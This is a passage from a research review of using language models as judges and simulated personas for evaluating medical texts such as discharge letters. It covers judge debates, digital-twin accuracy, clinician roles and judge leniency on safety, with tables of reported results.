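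The results for individual groups give some reason to doubt that the lay personas were faithful. With Claude, the children's group, which includes "Emily Thompson", a 4-year-old from Seattle, had a correlation of 0.35 with the education experts on whether a question suits young children. The group of education expert personas had a correlation of 0.36. Real preschoolers would be very unlikely to predict expert ratings that well, so the same model probably made much the same judgement in both roles. A more faithful child persona might well have agreed less with the experts and therefore scored worse on this test.

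### When a strict judge debates a lenient one

Song, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Beyond Consensus* that debate can make scores worse. They had six models judge 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, all of which people had rated from 1 to 5 on several criteria. In the main debate, one agent was strict and the other lenient. Each scored the text, read the other's scores and reasons, and revised its own scores over four more rounds. The final score was the average of the two agents' scores.

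Their main measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's scores and the human scores. Like the mean absolute error, it is in points on the rating scale, but it gives more weight to large errors. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Judge | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
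|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Debate, two neutral judges | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same debate, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

When a strict and a lenient judge debated, their average score ended up closer to what the strict judge gave alone, on both essays and summaries. On the essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.75 points below the human average and the lenient judge alone 0.09 points above it, so the midpoint was 0.33 points below. After the debate, the pair's average was 0.59 points below. Both agents started with the same prompts as when they judged alone, so the lenient agent must have lowered its scores more than the strict agent raised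 its own. On the summaries, the midpoint was 0.34 points below the human average, and the pair's average after the debate was 0.45 points below.

The prompts may explain why the strict role dominates. The strict agent must assume that an essay has flaws and accept only praise it can verify in the text. The lenient agent must lower any score it gave without evidence. A critic can quote a clumsy sentence as evidence, but often no single sentence proves that an essay is competent. This explanation is a guess, since Song and colleagues did not test different rules of evidence. They did test whether the agents were simply moving toward each other's scores. When they hid the scores and showed only the reasons, the agents stayed further apart and the error grew.

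Agreement between the agents did not indicate accuracy. With Qwen3.5-9B, one exchange narrowed the gap between the two agents' essay scores from one point to 0.09, but the scores they settled on were far below the human ones.

Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the unequal roles, because the error stayed close to the single judge's when both agents were neutral. The evidence is less clear for the order of the essays. The strict-lenient debate lowered the rank correlation by 0.080 and the neutral debate lowered it by 0.053, so discussion alone seems to account for much of that loss. By contrast, the strict judge alone ranked the essays almost as well as the single judge did. Adding a constant to the scores could correct a judge that is consistently too harsh, but it wouldn't correct the ranking errors a debate introduced.

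The averages also hide large differences between models. On the essays, GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 0.518 to 1.207 in the strict-lenient debate, while Gemma 3 27B's barely changed (0.528 and 0.526). Qwen3.5-27B did better in a neutral debate than alone.

The lenient judge had a low error because the human ratings were also high, averaging 4.29 for the summaries. That doesn't justify making every judge lenient. Some panels of clinical judges, discussed later, were lenient throughout, and averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

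### Why the two results are compatible

MAJ-EVAL's personas differ mainly in what they look for. One checks whether the evidence fits the patient and another whether the summary is specific enough, so each can point out something the others missed. The agents in *Beyond Consensus* apply the same criteria and differ only in how harshly they apply them, so they have much less to learn from each other. MAJ-EVAL also keeps the debate within groups of similar stakeholders and tells each persona to keep its own perspective, while *Beyond Consensus* has two opposed judges debate. Song and colleagues state that they tested their own minimal design and did not replicate an earlier system.

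The studies also used different measures and models. Chen and colleagues report only correlations, which would not reveal a downward bias like the one Song and colleagues found. MAJ-EVAL used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, while *Beyond Consensus* used GPT-4o-mini and models with at most 27 billion parameters.

So personas with different, well-grounded criteria could improve a ranking even if a strict persona lowers the scores in a debate. Neither study shows that a panel is necessary. A single judge with all of MAJ-EVAL's extracted criteria in its rubric might do as well for much less money, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

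### What an average hides

This example uses invented scores for two drafts about the earlier patient, who came into hospital injecting fondaparinux and went home on apixaban. Draft A says only "started on apixaban". Draft B explains that the tablet replaces the injections, but in technical language. A clinician persona scores each draft for safety, and two patient personas score it for clarity.

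| | Clinician: safety | Patient 1: clarity | Patient 2: clarity | Average of three personas | Average of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1 (unsafe) | 5 (clear) | 5 (clear) | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Draft B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

Draft A has the higher average score across the three personas, even though it might lead the patient to take two anti-clotting drugs at once. If the hospital requires an average of 3.5, draft A passes and draft B fails. Draft A would also pass a majority vote, because two of the three personas would find it acceptable.

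Averaging by group, as MAJ-EVAL does, gives the clinician as much weight as both patients together, and draft B wins. But the clinician's weight depends on how many groups there are. If the investigator adds a family caregiver who gives draft A a 5 and draft B a 3, draft A averages 3.67 across the groups and draft B averages 3.33, so draft A is ahead again.

Averaging makes sense when several raters answer the same question and make independent mistakes. If four clinicians each misjudge safety by about one point, and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be off by about half a point. But the clinician and the patients in this example answered different questions. The patients were right that the note is easy to read, but their scores are not evidence that it is safe.

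Reporting each group separately avoids the problem. The report on draft A would read "safety 1, clarity 5 and 5" and include the clinician persona's reason, which is that the note does not say the injections have stopped. The hospital could then refuse to release any draft with an unresolved safety warning and use the clarity scores only to choose among the rest. MAJ-EVAL's written summary could also preserve the warning, but a program that uses only the average would still release the note.

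Letting any persona block a note increases false alarms. If three personas each independently flag 10% of sound notes by mistake, together they will block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the sound notes. Personas that run on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure, but a persona as harsh as the strict judge in *Beyond Consensus* could make it much higher. Requiring each warning to name the missing or false fact helps, because a clinician can check "no stop date for fondaparinux" against the record much faster than a bare score of 1.

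A debate between the clinician and patient personas would be a poor substitute for separate scores. Once the clinician mentioned the injections, the patients might change "clear" to "unclear". The average would then be safer, but it would no longer show how the note reads to a patient at home with no clinician to point out what is missing. The scores from before the debate do show this, so an investigator who uses debate should keep them too.

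## How faithfully simulated people reproduce real people's answers

Keeping the patient personas' scores separate from the clinician's helps only if the personas score texts much as real patients would. Most research on how closely simulated people's answers match real people's comes from outside medicine. The simulated people answered survey questions, played games for money or took part in experiments, and few judged a text. But several studies compared each simulation with the person it represented, which nobody did for the parent and child personas in MAJ-EVAL.

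### Believable characters

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues placed 25 characters in a small computer-game town. Each character started from one paragraph about its job and relationships, and ChatGPT generated the character's actions and speech. The system kept a written log, called a "memory stream", of everything the character had seen and done. The full log was too long for the model to read at once, so before each action the system searched it for entries that were recent, important and relevant to the situation.

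Two other processes used this log. In reflection, the model drew general conclusions from the entries, for example about another character's interests. In planning, it wrote a schedule for the day and divided it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It could revise the plan when something unexpected happened. The model added its conclusions and plans to the log, where they influenced later behaviour.

The researchers then interviewed the characters, asking questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" They showed 100 participants a replay of one character's life and asked them to rank five answers to each question from most to least believable. One answer came from the full system and three from versions with some parts switched off. The fifth came from a paid online worker who had watched the same replay and answered in the character's voice. The full system ranked first, and its answers were ranked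 lower each time the researchers removed reflection, planning or the log. The human role-players came fourth, and their lead over the version without any log was not statistically significant.

An answer is believable when it matches what a viewer expects. Viewers could catch some factual errors because they had access to the log. For example, one character said he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about a candidate. But the characters weren't based on real people, so nobody could check whether someone with the same job and family would have answered that way. Real people also don't always match what strangers expect. A retired nurse who can't follow her own discharge letter is less believable than one who can, so an investigator who selects patient personas for believability will probably leave her out.

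### Answers from 1,052 real people

Measuring accuracy requires a real person's answers to the same questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected such answers from 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision, which also changed the paper's title.

An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

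Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same questions as each participant, using one of five kinds of information about that person. When the input included survey answers, the researchers removed the questions whose answers the model had to predict. The table shows how often the model chose the participant's own answer on the General Social Survey. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages.

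| Basis of the answer | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest | Share of the way from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
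| Participant's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Simulating people from their age, sex, race and politics reproduced their answers barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better. This is a bad sign for short persona prompts, since the paragraph described a real person in their own words.

The interviews helped a great deal, probably more because of what they covered than because of their length. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer outright for about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

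Training on the task didn't make up for missing information either. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the target questions. It reached 75.2% when it also had interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% with demographics.

In the economic games, even interviews and surveys about participants' lives and opinions did not improve the model's predictions of what they would do with money. The average error was 0.29 of the scale with this data, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 for a guess that everyone would make the average choice.

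Three of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results because they later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

### Why 92% is less impressive than it looks

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it seems fair to divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. The best simulation here then scores 92% (72.8 / 79.5). That is less impressive than it sounds, because always picking the most common answer, using no information about any individual, scores 75%. Random guessing, which was right 35% of the time, scores 44%.

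A fairer scale sets zero at the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, much as kappa sets zero at chance agreement. On that scale, the best simulation reaches (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, which is a good result for a model that never saw the answers. Demographics reach 5%.

The widely quoted claim that simulated people are 85% accurate comes from an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the figure is simulation accuracy divided by retest accuracy, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The current version of Park and colleagues' study reports the two accuracies side by side.

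The retest isn't a strict upper limit on a simulation's accuracy, either. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A simulation that always answers "yes" for her will be right 80% of the time, so it can score higher than her retest without containing more information about her views than she has.

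### Eight distortions

A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions that earlier research had reported. The last column shows how much of the difference between demographic simulations and real people disappeared when the model had interviews and surveys.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and surveys | Real people | Gap closed |
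|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (distance from the real average, in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression (spread of answers relative to real people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution (distance from the real distribution, in answer options) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation between two questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
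| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension (share of variation on it) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting (average correlation of attitudes with ideology) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects (simulated effect divided by real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality (leaning towards the choice that earns most) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction was 53.5%. The trained Qwen model closed a median of 69.3% of the gaps, but no method eliminated the distortions, and hyper-rationality didn't improve at all. The pattern can also change with the model, as demographic simulations with the older GPT-4o showed little variance compression.

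Variance compression matters most for a hospital that wants to know how many patients will misunderstand a letter. Suppose that patients' clarity scores for a letter average 3.5 out of 5, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and that anyone who scores it below 2 has misunderstood it. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 67 patients in 1,000 score it below 2. With simulated patients whose scores have the same average but only 0.70 of the spread, that number drops to about 16, and with 0.87 of the spread it drops to about 42. Despite the correct average, the hospital would miss most of the patients who misunderstood the letter in the first case and more than a third in the second.

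If the excessive links between answers carry over to ratings, a persona that finds a letter unclear will also tend to call it incomplete and unkind. An investigator would then see three complaints where a real patient would have made only one.

### What happens when the questions are new

Peng and colleagues tested simulations on questions much further from the data used to build them. They built digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, from participants' earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They gave GPT-4.1 all of each person's answers and used it to simulate those people's responses in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms, and 1,784 of the real people also took part.

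Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|
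| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full profiles were not statistically significantly more accurate than demographics alone, and were only 0.014 more accurate than no persona. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. On average, the twins' answers were 0.252 of the scale away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 from those of the same model given no information about the person, and 0.132 from those of twins given only demographic facts. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

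Park and colleagues repeated this comparison with their own participants and found the reverse for simulations given interviews and surveys. These matched the person on 73% of answers and matched a simulation without any personal information on 64%. Simulations given only demographics did resemble the one without personal information more, matching it on 75% of answers and the person on 61%.

The newer model may explain part of the disagreement, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall. How well the profile data matched the questions seems a better explanation. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes to family, religion and politics from other attitudes and from interviews about the same parts of life, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about things that the profiles hardly covered. Even an ordinary statistical model that used the same profiles,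 and learned from up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict, stayed below a correlation of 0.29. Those 500 answers didn't contain much information about the new questions.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, by Zhang and Ma (2026), supports this. On a personality test, twins given only the parts of the profile most relevant to personality did nearly as well as twins given the whole profile, while twins given demographics did worse. For a patient persona that judges discharge letters, a few of the patient's reactions to earlier letters may therefore be more useful than two hours of conversation about her childhood, though none of these studies tested this.

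### Correlating across questions or across people

Studies report both high and low correlations between simulated and real answers, partly because they calculate different things. In a hypothetical example, three people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a simulation gives the same set of answers for each person.

| | "My family matters to me" | "I trust my doctor" | "I enjoy filling in forms" |
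|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Simulation of each | 7 | 5 | 2 |

A correlation across questions compares one person's answers with the simulated answers for that person. It is 0.97 for Ann and 0.99 for Ben and Carla, because almost everybody values family above forms. A correlation across people compares everyone's answers to one question with the simulated answers to that question. For trust in doctors, the real answers are 6, 4 and 5, while the simulated ones are all 5. The simulation doesn't distinguish between the three people on this question, and Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero in such cases.

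They calculated their correlation of 0.20 across people, and note that the much higher correlations in the earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues were across questions. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. On 17 decision tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. The correlations across questions were medium to large.

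Correlation across people can also improve without accuracy improving. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

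The correlation that matters depends on what the persona evaluator is used for. An investigator choosing between several drafts of a letter needs them ranked correctly for a typical reader, and a simulation that treats all patients alike might do that. Predicting which patients will struggle with a particular letter requires a high correlation across people, where the simulations are weakest.

### Simulated members of a group

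Many persona prompts describe a group rather than a specific person. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models' answers to such prompts with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which of these two sets the models' answers resembled more.

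On questions about the identity itself or a political issue, models playing a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision often sounded more like the outsiders than like group members. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, because people rarely name their own identity when they write, so much of the text that mentions a group comes from people outside it. They also argue that training makes the simulated answers for a group less varied, because it rewards the most likely answer over less common ones. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, but did not remove the difference.

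The same thing could easily happen with patients. Much of the writing about "patients with low health literacy" comes from clinicians and researchers, so a persona with that label may reproduce a professional's idea of such a patient.

The models in that experiment date from 2023, but newer work has found related problems. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, finds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Its companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), finds especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

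Simulations may also be less accurate for patients with little schooling. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In the study by Park and colleagues, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best and worst education groups when the model had only demographics, and by 2.7 points when it had interviews and surveys. Richer data seems to narrow the gap, but only 2.3% of the participants had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%, so the study provides little evidence about the readers a discharge letter is most likely to confuse.

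Wang and colleagues also tested labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, which are closer to an evaluator's work. They found no sign that the models misportrayed groups in these tasks, because identity made very little difference to the labels, whether a person or a model gave them. This is reassuring about stereotypes, but it also means the persona added almost nothing to the judgement.

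### From attitudes to judgements of a text

A one-line persona such as "You are a 61-year-old woman who left school at 14" gives the model the kind of information that raised accuracy from 59.3% to 60.4%. Compared with a judge with no persona, it mostly adds the model's idea of how that group would respond on average. Investigators can still use such personas to explore what these readers might object to, but twenty of them are not equivalent to a sample of twenty patients.

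Judging a text differs from reporting an attitude, however, and the difference could make personas more or less faithful. An opinion about religion comes almost entirely from the person, whereas a rating of a letter also depends on the letter, which the model can read. The model can notice a missing telephone number, for example, even if it has little information about the patient. But a patient's judgement depends on what she doesn't know, and models are bad at simulating ignorance. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, which involved the number of African countries, twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases, regardless of whom they were simulating. Such a model may well interpret "apixaban" correctly when playing a patient who has never heard the word. A later section covers experiments that test this more directly by having patient personas read discharge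 summaries.

In one task in the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins rated the creativity of others' ideas, and they marked ideas down for coming from humans. A persona that compares a physician's summary with a model's should therefore not be told who wrote which.

Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, studied a task even closer to evaluating text. They built 3,200 personas from Canadian answers to an international survey of adult skills and had GPT-5-mini play each persona and assess 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. After reading a short description of a policy, each persona rated from 1 to 6 how much it supported the policy, how effective the policy would be at improving adults' understanding of AI, and how likely the persona was to benefit from it.

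| Personas' use of digital technology at home | Own benefit: 4 or more | Effectiveness: 4 or more | Support: 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ever | 12.3% | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Below typical | 47.0% | 31.0% | 99.4% |
| Typical | 57.7% | 37.5% | 99.7% |
| Above typical | 63.4% | 39.1% | 99.8% |

Across all personas, 99.5% of the support ratings were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 56.4% for benefit and 35.9% for effectiveness. A single question about approval would have shown only near-universal enthusiasm, much like the opinions in the Pew report. Separate questions revealed differences, some of them sensible. Personas that used less technology expected less benefit from 19 of the policies, but more from free introductory courses on AI, which the government designed for beginners. For a discharge letter, this supports asking specific questions like those in the earlier patient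 prompt, since personas may always answer yes to "Is this letter good?"

But the study has no human ratings of the same policies, so nobody knows whether these differences are real. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the persona descriptions stated how much technology each person used, and that the model may have applied its own assumptions about such people. Only 48 personas had never used a digital device. One of them argued in a discussion that dominant firms had "the money and contracts to shape standards and win procurement". A real person who has never used a digital device might hold that view, but probably wouldn't express it in the language of a policy brief.

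The discussions also produced little real disagreement. The researchers paired personas that had rated a policy low on all three questions with personas that had rated it high, yet the second speaker opened by explicitly agreeing in 91.6% of conversations. The instructions to respond to the other speaker and keep adding new perspectives probably encouraged this. Das and colleagues recommend comparing the personas' ratings with those of real people, including adults with few digital skills. Ratings of the same 20 policies from even a few dozen adults who have never used a device would begin to show whether the 12.3% figure is accurate for this group.

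## How closely model judges in a clinician's role agree with clinicians

A clinician should be easier for a model to simulate than a patient with little schooling, because models are trained on a great deal of medical writing and the role does not require them to hold back medical knowledge. But a model has the same knowledge without the role, so the role may add no clinical judgement. Few studies have tested this by comparing the same model's judgements, with and without a clinical role, against those of real clinicians.

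### What an emergency role does to triage

In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues gave clinical roles to models performing triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care. The role was a single sentence, such as "You are an emergency department nurse", and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. For each patient, five medical models chose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care. The patients were 1,466 people who had come to an emergency department with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 people with less urgent complaints.

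The roles of emergency physician and emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 in the primary care cases. This is most likely because the roles made the models answer "emergency" more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. If most of the suspected stroke patients needed emergency care, answering "emergency" more often would raise accuracy for them and lower it for the less urgent patients, even if the model had become no better or worse at telling the two groups apart.

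Making the physician role cautious or bold barely changed how often the models answered "emergency". One model gave that answer in 72% of cases as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, and another did so in 85% and 87%.

The study gave these roles to the models that answered, so its results apply to judges only by analogy. Its three model judges had no clinical role. They ranked the explanations for the triage decisions and the replies to 466 risky questions from patients. On average, they ranked the replies written in clinical roles as safer, but they seldom agreed on individual cases, with a kappa between 0 and 0.1 for the top-ranked answer.

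Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a clinical role. For each task, the researchers used 50 cases on which the model judges were unanimous, 25 in which they preferred the clinical role's answer and 25 in which they preferred the other. On safety, the clinicians agreed only moderately with one another (an average kappa of 0.43, based on just 16 answers about which they felt reasonably sure). On the quality of the reasoning, they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their verdicts, so the researchers did not calculate kappa.

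Abdullahi and colleagues found that 77.5% of the clinicians' more confident safety verdicts favoured the clinical role, and they conclude that the clinicians validated the judges on safety. But the unanimous judges favoured that role in only half of the sampled cases, so the percentage does not measure agreement. If the confident verdicts came equally from both halves of the sample, the clinicians contradicted the judges in at least 27.5% of them. If the clinicians instead felt confident mainly where the judges preferred the clinical role, they neither confirmed nor refuted many of the judges' other verdicts.

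### A judge in the role of a dietitian or psychologist

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a model judge with clinicians. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers twice, once with a standard judge prompt and once with an extra sentence, such as "You are also a clinical psychologist." Ten lay readers for each field also took part.

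| Who chose | Agreement with the judge, no role | Agreement with the judge in the expert role | Agreement among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Clinical psychologists | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Lay readers, diet | 80% | 76% | – |
| Lay readers, mental health | 80% | 76% | – |

Guessing between two answers would give about 50% agreement. The judge without a role was about halfway between that level and the experts' agreement with one another, and the judge with the role was about two-thirds of the way there.

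The gain is probably only one question in each field, since each of the 25 questions is worth four percentage points and all the judge's figures in the table are multiples of four. The drop in agreement with lay readers is the same size. The pattern fits the researchers' explanation that developers train models largely on lay people's preferences and that an expert role moves the judge slightly away from them, but a difference of one question per group is too small to establish this.

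The experts and the judge also answered narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer or more accurate. If the role added clinical judgement, agreement should have risen on these questions too.

| Aspect | Mental health, no role | Mental health, expert role | Dietetics, no role | Dietetics, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 67% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
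| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Educational value | 60% | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Professional standards | 64% | 73% | 80% | 80% |

Averaged over the five aspects, agreement fell slightly in both fields, from 60% to 59% in dietetics and from 68% to 66% in mental health. Each percentage rests on only about ten questions, so most of the changes could be chance. Agreement on clarity fell the most, from 70% to 40%, and the written explanations suggest why. The judge tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists often preferred short ones. One psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Expert roles made models favour technical detail when they wrote answers, and a role that had the same effect on a judge would increase its disagreement with the psychologists.

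The explanations also differed in that experts drew on knowledge from outside the text, while the judge mostly repeated details from the answers. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms, and a dietitian objected that another answer did not warn a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. The judge often overlooked harmful advice of this kind.

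The study used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and a current one would probably detect more. The study is still the closest available test of a clinician persona as a judge, and it gives little reason to think that telling a model in one sentence that it is a clinician enables it to detect what a clinician would notice.

### Agreement across healthcare studies

There is much more evidence on judges without a clinical role. Li and colleagues compared agreement rates between judges and experts from 13 healthcare studies published up to February 2026. The rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. Correlations between scores ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69.

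The review does not separate judges that played clinicians from those that did not, so its medians cannot show how the role affects agreement. Judges in a clinician's role are also not always compared with clinicians. MAJ-EVAL's clinician personas, for example, were tested against ratings from annotators who were not clinicians.

Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was 0.96 when four models together assessed multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, 0.89 when a judge checked 13,290 separate statements from accounts of hospital stays, and 0.73 for the quality of mental health counselling. This suggests that a judge of discharge notes will be more reliable when checking whether the record supports each sentence than when deciding whether the note is good.

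The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement even more than the task does. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, the judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a very easy standard. Suppose four experts answer yes or no and disagree on 40% of the texts. Either answer matches at least one expert on those texts, so a judge that tossed a coin would meet the standard on all of them and on about half of the rest, or about 70% overall.

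One judge agreed with experts on 80% of its verdicts, but kappa was only 0.59 because one category dominated the ratings. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.78 when validating unaltered medical concepts but 0.24 when researchers had altered them. The lower figure is more relevant for a judge meant to catch errors.

### Leniency on safety

An agreement rate counts all mistakes equally. In a safety check, passing a dangerous answer is usually worse than rejecting a sound one, so it matters which kind of mistake a judge makes as well as how many.

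*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer is too confident. It took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and removed the second half of the user's last message. In one, a woman six weeks after giving birth asked for a three-month plan for mild depression, and the rest of her message was missing. An answer passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it gave definite advice as though the message were complete.

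Four models wrote 200 answers, and the same four judged all of them. Afrasyab describes no clinical role for the judges. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts or the names of the models. The table compares the judges with each clinician. The stricter clinician failed 24 of the 50 answers, and the figures for wrongly passed answers treat that clinician's labels as correct.

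| Who judged | Answers passed | Wrongly passed | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Panel: at least two judges pass it | 82% | 16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Panel: all four judges pass it | 62% | 8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
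| More lenient clinician | 70% | 11 | 0.47 | – |

All four judges passed significantly more answers than the stricter clinician did. The cuts were crude, and some left a question that a model could still answer or a request that was not clinical, such as rewriting a text. These cases do not explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points in the 28 cases where a clinical question really did lack necessary information. That majority includes Afrasyab's own labels as a third rater, but the comparison with the stricter clinician does not depend on them.

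If an answer needed only two passes from the panel of four judges, the panel wrongly passed 16 answers, almost as many as the most lenient judge. Requiring all four judges to pass an answer halved that number, but Grok alone did about as well.

The panel helped so little because the judges made many of the same mistakes. If they had erred independently, at the rates in the table, all four would have passed only about two of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician failed. They unanimously passed eight. Even a unanimous pass was weak reassurance, because the stricter clinician failed about one in four of the answers that all four judges passed, and the more lenient clinician failed about one in six.

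A judge may also be lenient towards its own writing. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges passed an average of 70% of them. About ten points of that difference remained after allowing for GPT-5.5's general leniency, although the sample is too small to rule out chance for a single model. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models at avoiding overconfident answers when it was the only judge, and third according to the others. A hospital that drafts its discharge notes with one model should therefore have a different model judge them, because the first model would still miss the same problems if told to act as a nurse.

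Judges also overrated safety in *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026), a set of 911 questions and answers based on Indonesian clinical nutrition reports. GPT-4o-mini scored models' answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and safety by comparing them with nutritionists' answers. The paper's main text gives this judge's model and rubric but doesn't mention a clinical role. A registered dietitian and two nutritionists rescored 50 of the answers. GPT-4o-mini and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, both gave safety scores well above the human consensus.

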